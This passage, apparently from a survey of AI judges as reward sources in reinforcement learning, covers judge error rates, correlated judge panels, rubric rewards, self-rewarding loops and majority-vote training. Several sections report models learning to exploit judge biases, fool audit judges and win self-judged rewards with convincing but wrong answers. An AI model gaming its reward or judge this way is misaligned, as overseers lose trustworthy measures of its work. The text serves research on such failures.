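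When there is no reference, the information usually comes from a different model's knowledge, so the judge's ability limits what it can contribute. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges without a reference tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. If the judge's own solution is wrong, it may reject a correct sample. On hard maths problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. A more knowledgeable judge can make a large difference. Gupta and Joshi report that in Plesner and colleagues' coding experiment, replacing the 4-billion-parameter judge with a 30-billion-parameter one raised the best validation score from 0.704 to 0.871.

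A judge that runs a program or looks up a source can get information that neither model has and that does not depend on the judge's own judgment, although it can still misread the result. Sometimes a tool can replace the judging model. Kumar and colleagues built a checker from a small model that only tests whether one statement follows from another. When the answer stayed close to its source, this checker found 92.7% of the errors that people had marked, compared with 91.5% for a language model given the same source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase the source, it did little better than chance.

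### Questions of value

The written principles in Constitutional AI define, at least in part, what counts as a good response. Whether an answer is too blunt, or whether an assistant should refuse a request, depends on what somebody wants from the assistant, and developers write this down in the principles. There is no answer key to check the principles against, whereas a reference answer such as 17 × 24 = 408 is correct whatever the judge's instructions are.

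When an AI judge applies a written constitution, "correct" means "in line with the principles". People wrote those principles, so they are a source of outside information. Even a copy of the trained model can therefore add information when it applies a constitution that the trained model has never seen. The amount is limited because a few pages of principles cannot settle every case, and the judge fills the gaps with whatever it learned in pretraining about words like "harmful" and "respectful".

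This kind of training can go wrong in two ways. The judge can misapply the principles, which developers can detect by having people apply the same text to the same answers. The principles can also fail to express what their writers wanted, in which case even a judge that applies them perfectly rewards the wrong behaviour. People also disagree with one another, which limits how often a judge can agree with any one of them. The 2023 figure of about 80% is therefore hard to interpret, because the disagreements may be errors or legitimate differences of opinion.

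Some of a judge's errors can be detected without a standard to check them against. If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one verdict must be wrong under any standard that ranks the answers. *TrustJudge* reports cycles like this, or ties that contradicted each other, in 15.2% of the sets of answers that Llama 3.1 70B compared. Most of the contradictions involved ties. Adding the judge's probabilities over both orders of presentation reduced the share to 4.4%. A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so this test misses some errors.

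### How often judges are wrong

Maths problems have an answer key, so researchers can measure both kinds of error. Cai, Wang and colleagues measured the two error rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), and Gupta and Joshi report them. The last column of the table applies those rates to the earlier example of a model that is right on 20% of its samples.

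| Checker | T | F | J | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Language model judge | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 38% |

The judge was worse than the rule on both counts, especially in accepting wrong answers. A method such as STaR, which trains on whatever the checker accepts, would get a clean dataset from the rule and a mostly wrong one from the judge. The judge's errors would harm GRPO less. If the errors were random, the average advantage of correct samples over wrong ones would be 2.34 with the rule and 1.01 with the judge, so training with the judge would still move in the right direction, but at less than half the speed.

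Judges without extra training often err towards accepting answers, but specialized judges can err towards rejecting them. Gupta and Joshi cite a maths reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its J of 0.59 is not much higher than that of the judge in the table, yet 88% of the samples it accepted from the same model, which is correct 20% of the time, would be correct. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to reject than a model's own mistakes.

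Judges' error rates also depend on the difficulty of the problem, which averages obscure. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, judges without a reference wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Wrong rejections do the most harm on hard problems, where correct answers are rare and training most needs to reinforce them. Judges can also be led to accept answers that contain almost nothing.

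### Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch

A judge's error rates depend on whose answers it reads. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks and then judge one another's solutions without a reference. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. Since J equals T minus F, it cannot exceed the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. This judge's J was therefore at most 0.68 on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's.

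The reason seems to be that weak and strong models make different kinds of mistakes. Weak models contradict themselves or get simple calculations wrong, which a reader can spot without knowing the answer. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason carefully from there, so the result is wrong but looks coherent. When Zhou and colleagues had another model search the solutions for surface errors, it found fewer in those from stronger models.

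Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found the same trend within one model family. They kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge and gave it solutions to school maths problems from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the half-billion-parameter model and 55% from the 14-billion-parameter model. Beyond seven billion parameters, the differences were within the margin of error.

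A stronger judge removes much of the problem if it can solve the task itself. On hard competition problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Its J was still around 0.80. A better judge may not help on the hardest problems, where judges in Zhou and colleagues' maths tests levelled off at a J of about 0.3, however well they solved problems themselves.

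Both studies compared different models rather than following one model as it improved through reinforcement learning. Their results still suggest that a fixed judge's J will fall over a successful training run, even if the model never learns to trick the judge. That would be a reason to replace the judge during the run.

The judge's verdicts won't show that training is making a model worse. Rajput and colleagues ran a system in which GPT-4o-mini checked a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, and a stronger model replaced the rejected ones. The smaller model then trained on the replacements. In every round, according to the judge, about 3% of the answers the system delivered were wrong. The true figure ranged from 14% to 32%, because training was making the smaller model worse. This was a single run, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

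### Judge accuracy and the direction of training

*VerifyBench* describes training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on maths problems, using judges of different quality that could all see the reference answer. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges that scored 81% or less on the benchmark left the model worse than before training, while those that scored 92% or more improved it.

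| Judge | Accuracy on *VerifyBench* | J | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Better |

The second row conflicts with the theory for random errors, under which a J of 0.62 should only have slowed learning. The judge's errors may have been systematic, and the model may have learned to trigger them. Or the judge's J may have been lower on the trained model's outputs than on the benchmark, whose samples came from 22 other models. Either way, a judge needs a much higher measured J than a checker with random errors. None of the judges in *VerifyBench*'s comparison reached 81% without the reference answer, so a developer without references should not assume their judge is good enough.

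Above this threshold, a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model will learn from its rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that a trained judge called xVerify was far more accurate than a rule at recognizing correct answers, but using it for the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points more than using the rule. Another judge, which worked through a checklist, was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better models. Training results depend on which of the judge's errors the model can learn to trigger repeatedly, and benchmarks don't measure this because they only count errors on a fixed set of answers.

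### Why adding judges helps so little

One remedy is to let several judges vote. If nine judges each had a 68% chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right far more often than any one of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

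To measure independence, Kohli calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors, which would be 0 if the errors were unrelated and 1 if they always coincided. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never bring the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The first five already supplied 1.96.

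The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, hardly more than the 71.8% of its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, although Kohli let these methods use the right answers.

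The task may explain part of this. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and a judge that sides with a large minority of readers counts as wrong. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a benchmark of preferences between answers, where it was right 93% of the time. The figures could be different for judges of long maths solutions.

Shared errors do more harm in training than one would expect from the vote count. Voting removes the mistakes that only one judge makes, which behave most like random noise. It leaves the mistakes that most judges make on a certain kind of answer, which a model can learn to exploit. Shared errors also make it risky to use one judge to audit another. Gupta and Joshi describe models that were trained against reasoning judges and then fooled the separate judge that the researchers had used as their standard. These models won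 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

### Rubric rewards

For long answers to open-ended questions, many developers now have the judge score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives five points for advising an emergency call, three for asking how long the pain has lasted and two for mentioning possible causes. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of points earned, so an answer that meets only the first and third gets 0.7. Checking one narrow criterion at a time is easier than rating the whole answer, and the judge can draw on the knowledge of whoever wrote the rubric.

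A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric itself is bad. For example, a judge might credit an answer with advising an emergency call when the answer only mentions that ambulances exist. A better judge would fix that error, but an answer that meets every criterion and also recommends a dangerous dose would still get full marks if the rubric doesn't mention doses.

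*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares judges with a panel of frontier models from other families. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak judge credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and missed 6.8% of met ones on medical rubrics, for a J of 0.83. On science rubrics the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%, for a J of 0.76. Both values compare well with that of the judge on MATH-500, but the weak judge's credit became less reliable during training. Among the medical criteria for which the model newly earned credit, the undeserved share grew from 39% to 65%. The reward kept rising without a matching improvement in the panel's assessments.

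A strong judge showed no such trend, so using one could prevent most of the misreading. Training still made the answers worse in other respects. They became more complete, because most criteria reward an answer for mentioning something, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. When judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. Here the judge applied the rubric well, but the rubric rewarded worse answers. The panel and the rubric-free judges are also language models and may miss the same errors as the judges under test, although the panel had been calibrated against experts in medicine and science.

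The quality of a rubric depends on what information its writer had. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when trained on rubrics written with a reference answer, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without one. In another study, a rubric with missing criteria did limited damage, but one with negated criteria cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9. Gupta and Joshi compare this to the difference between a small positive J and a negative one.

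To see how models find a judge's weaknesses, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in rubric judges and trained models against them. The models learned to exploit six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never found the other two. They were quicker to exploit biases closely tied to the task. An AI auditor that examined the training samples without access to the judge flagged all six runs in which models exploited a bias. That is encouraging, but natural flaws may be less distinct than these planted ones.

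### How developers use judges now

AI judges have become standard where no rule can check an answer. Gupta and Joshi describe reinforcement learning spreading from maths and code to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where rubrics and language model judges supply the reward. Training on maths and code still relies mainly on rules and tests, as R1's did, and recent work adds a judge to correct the weaknesses of those checks.

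The most direct way is an appeal, in which a judge rechecks each sample that the rule rejects. With the MATH-500 rates above, and assuming that the two checkers err independently, appeals would raise T from 89.6% to 98.3% but also raise F from 0% to 33.6%, so J would fall from 0.90 to 0.65. Appeals improve J only if the judge accepts fewer than about 9% of wrong answers. TinyV uses a small judge trained for this purpose, and Gupta and Joshi report that it added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy while increasing the time per training step by 6%. TinyV's false-positive rate is not known.

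Cai and colleagues use the judge more cautiously. It rechecks some of the rule's rejections only to estimate how often the rule is wrong, and the training step adjusts its weights for that rate. A judge's mistake about one sample therefore slightly distorts an average but does not directly reward a wrong answer. In a test where the rule rejected certain formats, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the errors that real rules make, it raised the score by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

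Tao, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) combine a rule with a reward model for a different reason. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, they argue that all-or-nothing verdicts discard information, because a partly correct answer earns the same zero as a useless one. A reward model's graded scores can separate the two. In GRPO this matters most on hard problems, where the rule often rejects every sample in a group and so provides no training signal. Graded scores restore the signal, but it then comes entirely from the reward model, on the problems where judges tend to be least reliable.

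## Rewards from the model judging itself

A fixed judge lets more mistakes through as the model it grades gets better. If the model grades its own answers, developers don't need a second model, and the judge can improve as the model does. But the judge can also get worse with the model, and nothing in the loop would correct it.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and on 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the scores and justifications in the grading examples, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers as people had. Each round then has five steps:

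1. A model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones. In the main experiments, a fixed chat version of Llama 2 did this, although the model in training can do it too.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average is the answer's score.
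4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. If the scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

The main result was a higher score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to 805 everyday prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of comparisons before the first round, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. The final score was higher than that of Anthropic's Claude 2, though all these models are now long outdated.

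AI judges supplied nearly all of this evidence. GPT-4 decided who won each comparison, and Claude 2 helped to choose when to stop training. The answers also more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to prefer long answers. The researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's. On GSM8K, which has an answer key, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues note that the training prompts contained little maths, and suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in maths, and has the model judge individual steps instead.

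Most of the judge's improvement came before the self-rewarding loop began. Its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 65.1% to 78.7% when the researchers added the grading examples, then to 81.7% over the two rounds of self-rewarding. The grading instructions mattered even more, since the model without grading examples agreed with people only 26.6% of the time, rather than 65.1%, when it used a differently worded five-point scale.

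A later paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), gives theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding, but its reward is the log-probability of the response. The guarantees therefore concern sharpening and don't show that a model's verdicts are reliable.

### Training the judge on its own verdicts

The self-rewarding loop trains the model to answer, so any improvement in its judging is a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judging. The model grades each answer 11 times, and for each prompt the researchers pick the answer whose grades vary most. The model then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing its gradings of that answer two at a time and deciding which is more accurate. DPO trains the model on these pairs of better and worse gradings, along with pairs of better and worse answers.

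Four rounds of training with the meta-judge raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding without it. Longer answers are less likely to explain the gain here, because the win rate corrects for length and the researchers favoured the shorter of two similarly graded answers. GPT-4 again graded the AlpacaEval answers, and the model improved only slightly on maths prompts.

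The meta-judge preferred the grading with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second, so its choices soon carried almost no information about which grading was more accurate. Training on them raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from bad ones. If a judge this generous has to accept or reject answers, its true-positive and false-positive rates both approach 100%, and J approaches zero. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two of the four rounds.

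### When the judge gets worse with the model

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (November 2026), Zhu, Jiang and colleagues studied how accurate a self-judge has to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that test safe behaviour, and used OpenAI's gpt-5 as the standard for both its answers and its verdicts on them. At the start, gpt-5 judged 89.9% of the answers acceptable, and 84.8% of the model's verdicts matched gpt-5's. Three rounds of self-rewarding raised the share of acceptable answers to 92.2%.

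The researchers then flipped some of the correct verdicts. When this reduced agreement to 80.6%, the answers barely improved. At 72.1% agreement, answer quality fell by 13.3 points over three rounds, and at 17.0% agreement it fell to 11.6%.

Most of this damage came from changes in the judge. With agreement at 72.1%, answer quality fell by 12.8 points between the first and third rounds when the judge changed with the model, but by 0.1 points when the researchers froze the judge. The same parameters produce both the answers and the verdicts, so training on bad verdicts can make the next verdicts worse.

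Three ordinary rounds of training, without any tampering, reduced the quality of answers from a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, from 88.6% to 45.4%. Changing only the prompts lowered the final quality further, to 39.9% when training concentrated on questions where the model's verdicts differed most from gpt-5's, and to 32.1% when prompts began with short texts designed to raise the model's score for its own answer without improving the answer. Zhu and colleagues proposed a defence that weakens the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 test answers. With this defence, the ordinary run ended at 84.4%, still below the 88.6% measured before training.

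These thresholds don't transfer to other models and tasks, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Raw agreement also doesn't show how well a judge detects bad answers. If each answer is simply good or bad and 89.9% are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with gpt-5 89.9% of the time. The actual judge agreed 84.8% of the time, which under the same assumptions is compatible with any J from −0.06 to 0.83.

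### The hidden-answer audit

Maths problems allow a firmer test, because an answer key can show whether the model and its judge are really improving. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model answered GSM8K problems in a fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which kept its accuracy low and left many mistakes for the judge to catch. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and graded them without seeing the answer key. It was then trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same question. A separate program checked the final answers on 1,319 test questions, and its results did not affect training.

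The judge's pass rate, the share of all answers it accepts, rose from 71.6% to 93.8% on average over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. By the end, the model accepted nearly all of its own answers, although about four out of five were wrong.

The size of this gap follows from the judge's two error rates. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, and T and F are again the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, its pass rate is $aT + (1-a)F$. Subtracting $a$ gives

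$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,F - a\,(1-T)$$

where $1-T$ is the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Wrongly accepted answers widen the gap and wrongly rejected ones narrow it. Before training, the false-positive rate was 0.651 and the false-negative rate was 0.036, so the gap was

$$0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 = 0.507$$

In one run, training raised the false-positive rate to 0.906 and left the false-negative rate at 0.035. With the average accuracy of 0.202, the formula gives

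$$0.798 \times 0.906 - 0.202 \times 0.035 = 0.716$$

The average gap over the three runs was slightly larger, at 0.735, which implies an average false-positive rate of about 0.93. More than two thirds of the gap therefore existed before training. Training added the rest and lowered J from 0.31 to 0.06, removing most of the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

This judge's errors were systematic. If they had been random, a J of 0.31 would have been enough for slow progress, as in Rad and colleagues' experiments. Instead, many preference pairs could only train the model to exploit the errors. If all problems were equally hard, all four answers would be wrong on 39% of them (0.791⁴), and a pair drawn from such a problem would train the model toward the wrong answers its judge prefers.

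Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the wrong answers on a subset of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after it. Because the same judge graded both sets, the increase can't be explained by the judge becoming more lenient, as it did in meta-rewarding. The newly accepted answers were shorter and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

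### Exact rewards, stronger models and other judges

To test whether the judge's reward caused the inflated pass rate, Zhou repeated the training with rewards from the answer key. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy changed by less than 0.01. The training algorithm and the questions were the same, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts.

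The gap was much smaller when the model was usually right. It can never exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong, because those are the only answers a judge can wrongly accept.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 32.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
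| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 | – |

The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. With reasoning switched on, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but there were few wrong answers to accept. The single run in that setting also used a modified set of problems.

Judges that the model had never trained against also overrated these answers. The table shows how those judges graded the answers from one run before and after training.

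| Judge | False-positive rate before | After | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B, from Google | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Requiring three judges from different developers to agree helped little, because they tended to accept the same wrong answers. Using this panel as the reward left accuracy unchanged but raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

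When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the effect appeared in only three of five runs. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in those three and didn't rise in the other two. The weakness also appears when the model is allowed to reason. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B reason normally about recent programming problems, then used its own verdicts to select one of 16 programs for each problem. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of programs that passed the hidden unit tests only rose from 27% to 29%. Selection by the judge was enough to favour convincing mistakes, even without training.

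### Committing to an answer first

The judge accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers even when told to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer if in doubt. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the model's answer while solving the problem.

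Both figures come from the subset of 128 questions. On the full test set, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.96.

A judge that reads an answer and then grades it can be swayed by how plausible it looks. A judge that has independently committed to an answer can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

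$$F \le 1 - c$$

where $c$ is the share of the problems that the judge solves correctly. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them as a judge, so the limit was 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong solutions seldom end in the same number. The 71.9% was ten times the limit, so that judge can't have been solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions were.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the commitment, but extra reasoning probably contributed too. The ordinary judge had to reply in a short fixed format that put the score before the explanation. The same model solved 21% of the problems when it answered in a fixed format without reasoning and 93% when it worked them out as the committed judge, so the judge was a far better solver than the model it graded.

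Committing to an answer first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problems. If it solved only 30% of them, the formula would allow a false-positive rate of up to 70%, and the judge would also reject many correct answers. In the programming experiment, having the judge write its own solution before scoring the program reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for the 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The method works best when answers are short enough to compare exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

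Zhou also used the independent solver as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the model's accuracy stayed flat. Training was short and had few correct answers to reinforce, because the model can't do most of these sums without working them out. Even training on the answer key had added only three points, so the faulty judge had done little harm to accuracy. The independent solver's advantage was that its pass rate could be trusted as a measure of accuracy.

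It would be harder to keep the judge independent if it reasoned in the same way as the model it grades, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes. The model in the earlier example gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. If that model also acted as the judge and committed to its own answer before grading, its verdict would amount to a vote between two of its own samples, and it would accept that wrong answer more often than the right one.

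### When self-judging works

Self-judging works when the model can reliably test an answer instead of relying on how convincing it looks. One way to do this is to solve the problem first. In some tasks, checking an answer is so much easier than solving the problem that the judge doesn't need its own solution.

In a Countdown puzzle, for example, the player combines a few numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. For 4, 7 and 25 with a target of 53, one solution is 25 + 4 × 7. Finding it takes trial and error, but the judge can check it with one short calculation and needs no information beyond the puzzle.

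He and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 base models on 4,000 of these puzzles, using each model's own yes-or-no verdicts as the reward. Both solved more new puzzles than models rewarded for confidence. After about 200 steps, the reward accuracy (the share of samples given the correct reward) dropped as the models began to exploit the judge. It then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. The judge was therefore far from perfect, even though the answers were easy to check.

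He and colleagues tried two judging prompts. With either one, an instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version learned only with the prompt that told the judge not to look for its own solution. That instruction is the opposite of Zhou's remedy, but it suits Countdown because a puzzle can have several solutions, and a judge that accepted only its own would reject other correct ones. The judge is also better at checking expressions than at finding them.

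Proofs have no such simple test, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier model to check them. Mathematicians graded a selection of AI-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier learned to predict these grades, with a reward of one minus the difference between its grade and the experts'. It could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing faults. To prevent this, the experts also graded the verifier's written analyses, and a second verifier learned from these grades to check whether the faults were real. The meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had no such human grades, and it drifted towards favouring judgements that gave high scores.

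The model that writes the proofs starts as a copy of the verifier, but copying did not make it an honest judge of its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked a proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found errors. They therefore gave 76% of the reward for the proof's grade and 24% for an accurate self-assessment, both according to the verifier. If the analysis is otherwise faithful, the rewards are:

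| Verifier's grade for the proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't find a correct proof thus does better by admitting it.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the second verifier confirmed or rejected the faults it reported. A proof with enough confirmed faults got the lowest grade, and one in which no analysis found a real fault got a 1. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced all human grading, and in quality checks its labels agreed well with the experts' judgments.

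Repeated checking helps with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 attempts will find it 99.9% of the time. More attempts won't catch a flaw that the verifier never detects, just as several judges failed to catch the neat but wrong answers in Zhou's audit.

Human experts therefore graded the final contest proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Later systems have gone well beyond these results. This model's scores also reflect a large search, in which it wrote 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It is unclear how much of the success came from training on the verifier's grades and how much came from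 using the verifier to select and repair proofs.

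## Rewards from agreement among the model's own answers

Self-judging depends on a judge that can tell good answers from bad ones. Majority voting needs no judge, because it rewards samples whose final answers match. Those answers must be short enough to compare, so the method suits maths and multiple-choice questions but not essays or proofs.

### How test-time reinforcement learning works

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without using its answers, hence the name "test-time". For each question, the model writes 64 samples and a program extracts their final answers. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. Samples that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the samples. When the question comes up again, the updated model writes new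 samples, so the pseudo-label can change.

In the earlier example, four samples for 17 × 24 ended in 408, 398, 418 and 398. A vote makes 398 the pseudo-label, so the rewards are the same as with the misprinted answer key, and GRPO makes 398 more likely. TTRL can work only if the benefit from correct votes outweighs the harm from wrong ones like this.

They usually did in maths. The table gives pass@1 before and after training. AMC is an American maths competition that is easier than AIME, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

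| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% → 0% | 15.4% → 24.8% | 40.8% → 51.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 81.6% → 88.9% | 89.6% → 90.9% | – |

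Gains on GPQA were small, and the model that improved most on AIME got slightly worse on GPQA. Mistral-Nemo almost never solved an AIME problem, so few of its votes were for correct answers.

Part of the improvement probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. MATH-500 sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got only 25.9% right on the easiest level and 36.3% on the middle one. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the 3,072-token limit. TTRL cut this to 624 tokens and raised accuracy to 71.2%. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%. Some of these benchmarks may also have been in the Qwen models' pretraining data.

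After TTRL training, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single samples on AMC was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial 16-sample vote. Sharpening each problem separately would not achieve this, because a model that always gave its original majority answer would only match the initial vote's accuracy. The votes must therefore have improved during training.

### Why 92% reward accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds

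When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the majority vote gave the correct label for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards based on those labels were correct. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". A wrong sample should get a reward of 0, and it does even when the label is also wrong, as long as the two answers differ. They usually differed because the untrained model's mistakes were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its samples.

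Reward accuracy can easily be high when most samples are wrong. For a model with a pass@1 of 12.9%, a checker that rejects everything gives 87% of samples the correct reward, but the model learns nothing from it. GRPO depends on correct samples scoring higher than wrong ones for the same problem.

Suppose a model writes ten samples. Two are right, three share one wrong answer, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks the wrong answer that three samples share.

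| Samples | Reward from the vote | Reward deserved | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right | 0 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 3 with the same wrong answer | 1 | 0 | +1.53 |
| 5 with different wrong answers | 0 | 0 | −0.65 |

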